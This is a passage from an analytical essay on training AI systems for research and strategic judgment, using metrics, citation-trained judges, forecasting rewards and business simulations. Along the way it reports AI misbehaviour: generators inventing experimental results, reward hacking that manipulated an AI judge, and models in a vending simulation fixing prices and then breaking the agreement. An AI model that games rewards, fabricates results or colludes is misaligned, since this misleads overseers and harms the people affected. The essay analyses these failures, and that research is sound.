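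This has at least two possible explanations. One is that models are weaker at work that can't be checked automatically, because training has concentrated on checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks with less easily checked answers may not have sped up as much. The other is that people who judge a whole project may notice faults that a metric leaves out, so the same model would score well on the metric and badly with the judges. Epoch's study has signs of both, since the models' methods performed poorly and their write-ups were misleading.

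### Choosing the metric

Sherburn and Jaffe designed TasteVal's tasks to be easy to check, with quick and precise scores, and they don't present it as a test of all research taste. They warn that its results may overstate how well models would do in leading AI companies. They think progress on TasteVal has come mostly from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as adjusting settings and adapting known methods.

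That is close to the critics' objection. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on two case studies, existing tests of AI research are useful but limited to narrow tasks with verifiable answers. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example of impressive optimisation without new ideas. An AI method sped up a calculation in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the strategy was similar to the best human ones, "but executed better".

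TasteVal's own data support the objection only partly. Sherburn and Jaffe had a model sort 540 of the official AI submissions by novelty, and it classified none as containing an invented component. It also found no invented components in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, and 72% of those combined existing methods. So either 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention, or the tasks don't require it. AI models are also unreliable judges of novelty, so these zero counts are uncertain.

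Combining known methods well is still a skill, and much good research consists of doing so. The stronger objection is that TasteVal gives the Researcher a measure of success, which real researchers often have to create themselves. Sherburn and Jaffe tested this by hiding the metric on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, both falls could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the metric visible, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models compare with people.

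The models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The hidden score could reward a good choice of metric because someone had already decided what the real metric was.

FrontierML, a set of 25 machine learning problems from the company Synthetic Sciences, also has agents devise their own evaluation metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that agents get 12 hours to devise the metrics and their experiments, and that all five models in the first test fell below the target.

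At some point a person has to set a standard that doesn't come from an experiment. In TasteVal's example task, each of the nine languages counts equally, so better predictions in Zulu are worth as much as the same improvement in German. Somebody who weighted languages by their number of speakers would prefer a different selection of text, and might rank the same Researchers differently. Both scores would be exact, but a developer can't choose between them by running more experiments, because the choice depends on whom the model is for.

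### Choosing the problem

The Researcher in TasteVal can't choose a problem, although that choice is the narrow core of research taste. Anthropic's agents didn't choose theirs either. According to Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, a human's only meaningful role in that project was to propose the research direction.

Results can still show whether some choices of problem were good, as long as the problems serve one measurable goal. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set standard in as little time as possible, and they can work on any part of the process. In October 2024, one contestant introduced Muon, a new way of updating a model's parameters, and cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts this among the deep human contributions. Deciding to work on parameter updates was a choice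 of problem, and the shorter training time showed that it was a good one.

A developer could train a system on many choices like this, with a stopwatch as the evaluator, and the system would learn which problems to solve to reach a goal. But a stopwatch can't show whether making nanoGPT faster was a better use of time than, say, developing a better test for deception. The two goals have no common unit, and any unit someone invents will reflect that person's view of how much each goal matters.

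*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that research taste has extremely long feedback loops and that "the only judge is time and impact in the real world." This is too strong for choosing experiments, where TasteVal gets an answer in about two days. The argument is more convincing for choosing goals, where much of the evidence is what other people do with the work over the following years.

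## Can citations and later publications replace a judge?

Researchers normally cite a paper when they build on it, and databases hold citation counts for millions of papers. A developer could use these counts to reward a system for proposing the kind of work that others go on to use, without asking reviewers to judge any proposals. The counts would then be a proxy for importance, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

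### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in two stages in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, because citation rates differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and at least 30%. About 83% of the pairs are from physics.

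In the first stage, a language model read the title, abstract and date of both papers, reasoned about them in writing, and predicted which had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A program could check the answer by comparing the two citation counts, so the judge itself learned from a verifiable reward.

Tong and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 new pairs. A model had to pick the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best trained judge, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, scored 82.7%. The best model without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 81.6%. That gap could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. The Qwen3 model's improvement over its own score before training is more impressive.

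| Test of the 30B judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology papers from a different archive | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
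| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

What the judge learned clearly carries over to later papers and, to a smaller extent, to other fields. It also depends on more than who wrote the paper. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers in each pair were linked to the same computer scientist, and in a separate check where their topics were closely matched.

But these are fairly easy pairs. In the main test, the winner had at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many. The review-score test compared papers from the top tenth of submissions with papers from the bottom tenth, and their scores typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. That wide gap helps explain how a judge trained on citations could predict review scores so well, even though Cortes and Lawrence found almost no link between citations and review scores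 among accepted papers. Choosing between proposals that have already survived some filtering is harder because they are closer in quality.

The judge's written reasoning also shows what it bases its choices on when fame is visible. When comparing Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on extracting structured information from text, it correctly predicted that the Gemini report would be cited more, giving "brand power, scope, and immediate impact" as its reasons. In another pair, it called a paper on formal verification "rigorous and valuable" but chose a report on a new language model, again correctly, because it expected that report to attract more attention. Both answers correctly predicted citations, but they provide little evidence about which project was the better use of anyone's time.

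### A generator trained on the judge

In the second stage, the judge supplied the reward for a second model, which learned to propose research. This generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up. It made eight attempts per paper, and the judge compared every attempt with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for each idea was its win rate in this tournament:

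$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons the idea won}}{G-1}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas in the group, so each idea faces $G-1$ others. An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The score is relative, so the best of eight poor ideas can still score 1.

The tournament judge was a smaller version with 4 billion parameters, and the larger of the two generators had 30 billion. After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers were newer than any used in training. The corresponding figures for the smaller generator were 76.5% and 76.0%. The larger generator also competed against three leading models of the time, winning 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 54.2%.

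These win rates come from votes by GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no experiments and no human comparison of the ideas. For each pair, the models answered the question the judge was trained on, which of two papers has more citations. The win rates therefore show that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models predict will be cited. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by pointing out that it picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but real abstracts describe completed work, unlike the generated ones. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' potential impact and suggest carrying some of them out.

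A comparison within the study suggests that citations explain only part of the 81.5%. Tong and colleagues also trained the generator with the small judge before that judge had learned from citations. The resulting ideas beat the original model's in 73.0% of comparisons. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about 23 of the 31.5 points gained appeared without any citation data. Learning from citations helped, but most of the gain probably came from writing what language models in general rate highly.

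The published examples suggest what that might be. One starting paper argued that a popular form of reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already knows. The trained generator proposed a remedy and wrote an abstract reporting that it had worked in mathematics, programming and science. The untrained model's abstract also reported successes, so training didn't cause this, but the judges were comparing invented results. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

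Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove some of these cues. They objected that Tong and colleagues' pairs didn't compare ideas for the same research goal, so a judge could rely on a topic's popularity or the phrasing of results. They used a language model to extract the goal and main idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. Their reward model then sorted each paper into one of five levels of citations per year. It chose the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

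A generator trained on this reward produced ideas that a majority of three AI evaluators called impactful 51.66% of the time, up from 30.66%. The evaluators compared each idea with one from a real paper that had the same goal. All three ranked the trained generator first, but GPT-4.1 called 81.8% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the absolute figure means very little. The ideas also included invented results again. One idea, for detecting fake faces shown to a face-recognition system, claimed state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it.

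### Judging ideas without their results

A person choosing what to work on can't read an abstract that reports the results. A small test in late 2025 came closer to that situation, using 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers ranked the papers by citation velocity, the rate at which each gained citations in its first 15 months. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, without results, and other models compared the ideas in pairs to produce a second ranking.

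Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this. Telling them that only citation velocity mattered made no difference, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking.

Untrained models did well in Tong and colleagues' test, so a lack of training doesn't explain the failure in this one. This test used different material. All 38 papers dealt with one topic and had at least 20 citations, so there were no obvious losers, and the models couldn't see which methods had worked. With so few papers, some of the failure may also be due to chance.

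A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote recent papers as anonymous proposals, each with a research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. They then gave Tong and colleagues' judge several kinds of proposal pairs, for each of which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source of the preference | Tong and colleagues' judge | Xin and colleagues' reward model |
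|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60.6% | 72.4% |
| Conference reviews | 51.6% | 67.8% |
| Experts comparing a human idea with an AI idea | 20.0% | 98.0% |
| Experts comparing two AI ideas | 52.0% | 94.0% |

On citations, the judge was the best of 23 existing evaluators, but this skill did not carry over to the other three rows. The last row matters most for training, because a tournament judge only compares AI-written ideas. There, the judge's agreement with the experts was about chance. That row has only 50 pairs, and the judge was trained on abstracts rather than proposals, so it may do somewhat better on abstracts. The 20% score is harder to explain this way. Several ordinary reward models also scored far below chance on those pairs, so the preference for AI-written ideas probably didn't come from training on citations, but that training clearly didn't remove it.

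The right-hand column of the table shows the results of Xin and colleagues, who trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 19,670 pairs. The pairs came from citations, conference reviews and artificial comparisons, such as human ideas against AI ones. The model may therefore have reached 98% partly by recognising AI writing. Combining sources is still sensible, since reviewers and citing authors don't make all the same mistakes.

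They also had people check the results. For each of 60 topics, their reward model and GPT-5.5 each picked the best of seven AI-written ideas, and two experts compared the picks. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the reward model's pick 63.3% of the time, although a difference that size could be due to chance. This is better evidence than a vote among language models. But the experts saw only the proposals, and Si and colleagues found that such ratings are weak predictors of how a project turns out.

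### Comparing proposals with what came next

Citations can score only papers that exist. To score a new proposal, a developer can give a system the literature up to some date and check whether researchers later did what the system proposed. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) did this with 200 AI ideas based on what was known in June 2023, comparing them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score depended on the citations and venue of the best paper that closely resembled it, and was zero if no paper did.

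Ideas from a system that first looked up related papers averaged 0.297, and ideas from the same model without that help averaged 0.119. An AI judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. In the first group, ideas that the AI judge considered more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concluded that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

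That may be true, but the scoring would produce some of this pattern anyway, because the more unusual an idea is, the less likely somebody else is to publish it within 30 months. Jiang admits that the method favours conformity. An idea that would have founded a new field scores zero if nobody tried it.

*IdeaTaste*, the comparison of 90,000 AI proposals with the papers of 2026, includes a check on this problem. It measures agreement on five parts of an idea, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that level for ideas and about 26% for the literature they cited. The human level is itself low, at 10–14% for ideas, because researchers rarely duplicate each other's work.

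Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers, without being told which were which, to test whether the unmatched proposals were bad or just different. On expected success, proposals that resembled a real paper scored 15 points out of 100 below the papers, and those that did not scored 26 points below. So most of the unmatched ideas were probably weaker, rather than opportunities that everyone had missed. However, both groups of proposals scored about 11 points below the papers on overall rating, and the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the test was not really blind.

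The same data show why resemblance would make a poor reward. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Each model had only about 16 proposals in the review, but a gap of 24 points is large. Training on resemblance also encourages cheating. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a generator with an AI judge that checked its ideas against real abstracts, and reports many forms of reward hacking. In one, the output led the judge to fill in the missing idea while reasoning.

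The next steps that authors recommend at the end of their papers are another reference, available as soon as a paper comes out. Trehan and Chopra (2026) used these recommendations in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. They avoided citations because citations arrive late and partly measure the visibility of authors and laboratories. A model read a project's goal and results, then chose between a direction the project's authors had recommended and one taken from a similar paper. The test used 80 such pairs from 19 machine learning papers.

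The eight models chose the authors' direction in both orders in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. They chose the other direction in both orders in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. In a pilot with ten people, 61.1% of choices matched the authors', but each person saw only one order, so chance was 50% and the figure isn't comparable with the models'. A crude rule of choosing the direction whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of pairs, more than any of the models.

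Trehan and Chopra don't call the authors' choices correct, which seems wise, since authors may recommend what they have funding for and the direction from the other paper might have been better. The study's most useful finding for training may be that the models shared preferences. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently chose against the authors. If the models were wrong in those pairs, a vote among them would repeat their mistakes.

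### Predicting citations and earning them

Citations have advantages over reviewers as a source of reward, because they come from many people who have seen the results and had some use for the work. They also weaken premise 2, since a judge with 4 billion parameters improved a generator several times its size, at least as judged by other models. But a reward based on citations still comes from people's preferences, and combining the preferences of many people doesn't remove the habits they share.

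Some of those habits have little to do with importance. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), authors also cite work to criticise it or to fill in background, while a study that ends a false line of enquiry may get few citations because nobody continues it. Citation predictors use such patterns. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes one that uses the authors' reputation, the prestige of the venue and how fashionable the topic is. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) found that language models predict citations partly from whether a paper surveys earlier work and whether it mentions popular technologies such as cloud computing.

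Surveys attract more citations, so a judge that predicts citations is right to favour them. A generator trained on that judge could learn to propose surveys, and if everyone in a field wrote surveys, there would soon be no new research for them to cover.

A judge that predicts citations accurately on existing papers can still be a poor training target, as a simple model shows. Suppose a paper's citations depend equally on its importance and its fashionability, and that the two are unrelated. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would then also pick the more important of two papers 75% of the time, which would look like good taste. Now suppose a generator is trained to maximise the judge's predictions, and finds it easier to make ideas fashionable than important. Its predicted citations could keep rising throughout training while its ideas became no more important. The judge would still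 be accurate on the old papers, because they weren't written to score well with it. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which optimising a proxy too hard breaks its correlation with what it was meant to measure.

Claims of success would lose their value as a cue in the same way, because a generator can write "we outperform existing methods" without running an experiment.

Citation data also omit alternatives that researchers must compare when choosing a problem. Each of the 720,341 pairs contains two papers that people chose to write, usually after the work had gone well enough to report. The data include nothing about the projects those people turned down and little about the ones they abandoned. Citations are scarce too, because authors cite only so many papers. If many laboratories used systems that had all learned to recommend the same promising topic, the papers on it would have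 to compete for citations, and past counts would overstate how many the next paper was likely to get.

Tong and colleagues' generator could still have learned something about importance. To test this, researchers could carry out a random sample of ideas from it and from the untrained model, as Si and colleagues did with human and AI proposals, and have experts compare the finished projects without knowing which model each idea came from. At about 100 hours of work per idea, a large AI company could afford this. It would still need the human judges that citations were supposed to replace, but they would be judging actual results.

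## Can strategic judgment be trained on outcomes?

Importance in research has no score, but many strategies have a definite goal, such as keeping a rival out of a market or winning an election. A developer could reward a system for achieving such goals without needing a judge. This approach works extremely well in games.

### Games come with a score

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A short piece of code applied the rules and determined the winner of each game. The program learned to predict the winner from any position and used its predictions to search for better moves. After about three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

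The code that determines the winner of a Go game can't play Go, so in games the evaluator can be far less capable than the player. Similarly, a short program could score the experiments in TasteVal.

AI systems have also surpassed human experts at chess and the video game *StarCraft II*. But Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, point out that these abilities have not carried over easily to real strategy. Real strategic decisions commit resources in ways that are hard to undo, bring late and noisy feedback, and often have no clear precedent. A company that has sold a factory can't go back and try something else, the way a Go program can return to an earlier move. Go's rules also limit what an opponent can do. A rival company might cut its prices, copy a product or lobby for a new law, and nobody can list all its options for a computer to play through.

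### How many trials a real strategy needs

Luck is another difference, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose one strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time. A researcher wants to tell them apart by the usual standards, which means a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent trials needed for each strategy is

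$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.55\times 0.45+0.50\times 0.50\bigr]}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This would take 3,120 games, and AlphaGo Zero played that many in under three minutes on average. A company that decides once a year how to respond to a new rival would need more than 3,000 years to make that many decisions. A government that made four comparable decisions a year, such as those about trade sanctions, would need 780 years.

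Bigger differences take fewer trials to detect, and about 90 trials of each strategy are enough to tell a 70% success rate from a 50% one. But that is 180 comparable decisions, more than most executives make in a career, and gaps that large are probably rare between options that competent people still debate.

The calculation overstates the problem for training in one respect. A developer can learn from results without first proving that one strategy is better, and can pool results from thousands of companies. But pooling helps less when the results aren't independent. A recession can make hundreds of good strategies fail at once, and a strategy may stop working once enough rivals have seen it.

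### Simulated companies

Strategic decisions are easier to repeat in a simulation than in the real world. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days.

It starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer this from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if the money runs out.

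Chen and colleagues gave each of 16 models three runs. Only three models ever finished with more than they started with.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | – |

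GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so three runs are far too few to rank the models. Ranking them by their best run also favours models that take big risks. The fixed rules beat every model, but they had an advantage because Chen and colleagues had tried many settings in the simulator and kept the best, while each model had to work out the market during a single run. The rules' success is therefore some evidence that learning from outcomes works, at least inside a simulator.

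A system that learned this way might learn only how the simulator works. CEO-Bench models part of the competition with a formula that raises customers' expectations by a random 20–50% of each improvement in the company's product. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A good score therefore depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about rivals, whose behavior is one of the hardest things to know about a real market.

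The choice of score matters too. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. This barely lowered its score, which doesn't include what the company would be worth on day 501. Allen and McDonald tried to avoid this problem with a business school exercise in which the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology and a new one over eight periods. Their score combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, so someone had to decide how much the future should count. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students, but leading models from later in 2025 fell below it. The later models made high profits from the old technology and neglected the new one, so a score based on profit alone would have rated them higher.

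*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) has a model manage a lender's finances for 132 months. Each month the model can update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing, so it has to give up a chance to raise money to get a clear picture of the company. Across 11 models, only 16% of runs survived to the end, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion.

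Other simulations replace the formula with rivals run by models. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 days. The tested model runs one roaster and a fixed model runs the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. A score like this depends on the rivals, so *CEO Arena* (2026) replaces one rival at a time with a company that follows fixed rules and measures how the others' results change.

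Competing models that can communicate also find ways to profit that a developer may not want to reward. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, models run vending machines for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the final money balance as the main score. When Andon Labs let three models compete and email each other, the models began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Training on the final balance would encourage both the price-fixing and the broken promise whenever they raised that balance.

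A developer could penalize price-fixing and make the simulated market more realistic in other ways. But *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism and ease of scoring. Simple markets are easier to score because they leave out much of what makes business difficult.

### Forecasting as a checkable part of strategy

A company deciding whether to sell at a loss needs to predict how long its rival's money will last. Unlike the decision, that prediction is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, and developers already train models on questions like this.

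Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model searched for evidence published before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was

$$r = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score. This reward makes honesty the best policy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answering 70% earns 0.79 on average, while answering 100% earns only 0.70.

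After training, the model's average Brier score on 265 new questions was 0.254, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, scored 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market's prices scored 0.189. Training mainly made the model's stated confidence more realistic.

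*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had clearer success training a model on the outcomes of 1,028 events. The model forecast each event on several dates as news came in, so one outcome could be used to score several forecasts. On new questions, many with more than two possible answers, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. The model got better at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities. About a thousand outcomes were enough because what the model learned from one event, such as how far to trust a news report, could apply to different kinds of events.

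Developers can also get more questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) creates them in bulk from daily news. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model answers a batch of questions every evening, and the system trains it on the answers collected the next evening, discarding any question whose answer it can't retrieve. This gives the model quick feedback on next-day predictions, but little practice in predicting what a market will look like in five years.

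### How models compare with human forecasters

People are not good at predicting that far ahead either. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events around five years away. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, and the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate. A developer who rewarded a system for persuading prominent experts could therefore end up with a worse forecaster.

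In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people were consistently accurate, and called them superforecasters. Tournaments provide the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for reliable intuition. Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to be enough to forecast better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them with specialists on 38 questions about subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

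AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected that the comparison relied on extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024.

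The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem by having ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions during the same season. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put their latest lead at 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Adding weaker systems to the AI team didn't help, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

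Most of these questions resolve within a few months. Nobody yet knows whether the systems would also match people on the kind of five-year questions that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly, and testing that will take five years.

### Why a good forecaster may still choose badly

Forecasts are easier to score than actions because one outcome can be used to score every forecast of it. Afifi and colleagues had their model make eight attempts at each question and scored all eight against the same result. If the attempts had been eight plans for a company, it could have carried out only one, and nobody would have seen the results of the other seven.

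Past decisions by other companies don't fully solve this. Suppose half of all new rivals are weak and leave the market 90% of the time, and the other half are strong and leave 10% of the time. Suppose also that selling at a loss changes neither rate. Companies can often tell which kind they face, so they sell at a loss against 80% of weak rivals and 20% of strong ones. In the records, rivals will then have left in 74% of the cases where a company sold at a loss, and in only 26% of the others.

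A model trained on those records could forecast perfectly. If it were told that a company was selling at a loss, it would correctly give the rival a 74% chance of leaving. But a company that used the two forecasts to choose its strategy would sell at a loss and waste the money. The forecasts describe what usually happens when companies make a choice, while a strategist needs to know what effect the choice would have.

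For small decisions, experiments can show what would have happened under the other option. A chain of shops can cut prices in randomly chosen towns and compare the results with those in the rest. It can't test a merger this way, because it either merges with a competitor or doesn't. A simulator can simulate the alternative, but its result is only as accurate as its assumptions about how the competitor would respond.

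### Rating business plans

If outcomes are too scarce, a developer could have judges rate plans instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) tested models both as authors and as judges.

The researchers took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up programme, and had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, write a new plan for each from the entrepreneur's description of the problem. They also corrected the spelling and grammar of the originals. The 250 evaluators, who had investing experience, rated the AI plans 0.14 standard deviations higher without knowing which plans were AI-written. The AI plans did better only against originals that the programme had rejected, and no better against those it had accepted.

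In a second test, a language model scored 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of three to five investors. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025), AI models and experts ranked 60 business models in each of two studies. Single AI ratings were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined AI rankings tended to resemble those of the experts.

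Neither set of comparisons shows whether the businesses later succeeded. Experts and models could agree because both can recognise a sound plan, or because both rate the same kind of writing highly. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, human reviewers preferred AI research ideas before they were carried out, but not afterwards.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions by models, 346 experienced managers and three investors with MBAs. They all ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The human rankings correlated with the projects' eventual fundraising success at between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. With only 30 projects, that model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and picking the best of several models slightly inflates the figure. Even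 so, this is good evidence that a model can beat experienced people at predicting an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

The outcome was the amount of money raised, though, and Kickstarter backers usually decide from a pitch, before the product is ready. A system trained on such results would learn what persuades backers, whether or not the company delivers what it promised.

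## What faults does a system pick up from a judge's approval?

Kickstarter backers, investors and conference reviewers respond partly to how well someone presents an idea. According to premise 4, a system that trains on their approval will learn to exploit this. How much harm that does depends on whether making work more persuasive also makes it worse.

### A judge with a weakness for persuasion

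The earlier formula for picking the best of *n* proposals assumed that the judge's errors were random. Suppose instead that the judge gives each proposal the score

$$S = Q + cB.$$

Here *Q* is the proposal's quality, *B* is a persuasive feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as confident wording, and *c* is how strongly the judge responds to it. If *Q* and *B* are independent and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of *n* proposals will on average have

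$$E[Q] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}, \qquad E[B] = \frac{c\,m_n}{\sqrt{1+c^2}},$$

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is again the expected maximum of *n* normal draws. With *c* = 2 and 16 proposals, quality rises by 0.79 standard deviations and persuasiveness by 1.58. A perfect judge would have raised quality by 1.77. The biased judge is still useful, but a developer who watches only the score will see a gain of 3.95, of which quality makes up one fifth.

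A judge with random errors of the same size would also raise quality by 0.79. Averaging 16 such judges would increase the gain to 1.58 if their errors were independent, but averaging 16 judges who all have the same weakness for confident wording would leave it at 0.79.

As long as *Q* and *B* are independent, choosing by score never lowers quality. It can do so if persuasion takes effort that quality needs. Someone with a week to write a proposal can spend the last day checking that the dataset exists or polishing the introduction. The more persuasive proposals will then tend to be worse, which gives *Q* and *B* a negative correlation $\rho$, and the expected quality of the chosen proposal becomes

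$$E[Q] = m_n\,\frac{1+c\rho}{\sqrt{1+c^2+2c\rho}}.$$

With *c* = 2, this is negative whenever $\rho$ is below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.7, the highest-scoring of 16 proposals is 0.48 standard deviations worse than average, and adding more proposals makes it even worse.

Economists have long studied this problem in employment. A worker paid a bonus for one measurable task will sensibly spend less time on tasks that nobody measures. Hullman (2026) applied the argument to research in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. If AI reviewers reward signs of rigour such as robustness checks, authors will produce more of them and may put less work into better theory. Hullman concluded that people can game every AI reviewer.

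### How far a developer can push a reward model

The standard measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge everything would have cost too much, so a large reward model, whose scores were called "gold", stood in for the human judge. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked how the gold score changed.

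They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.4 for 16 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

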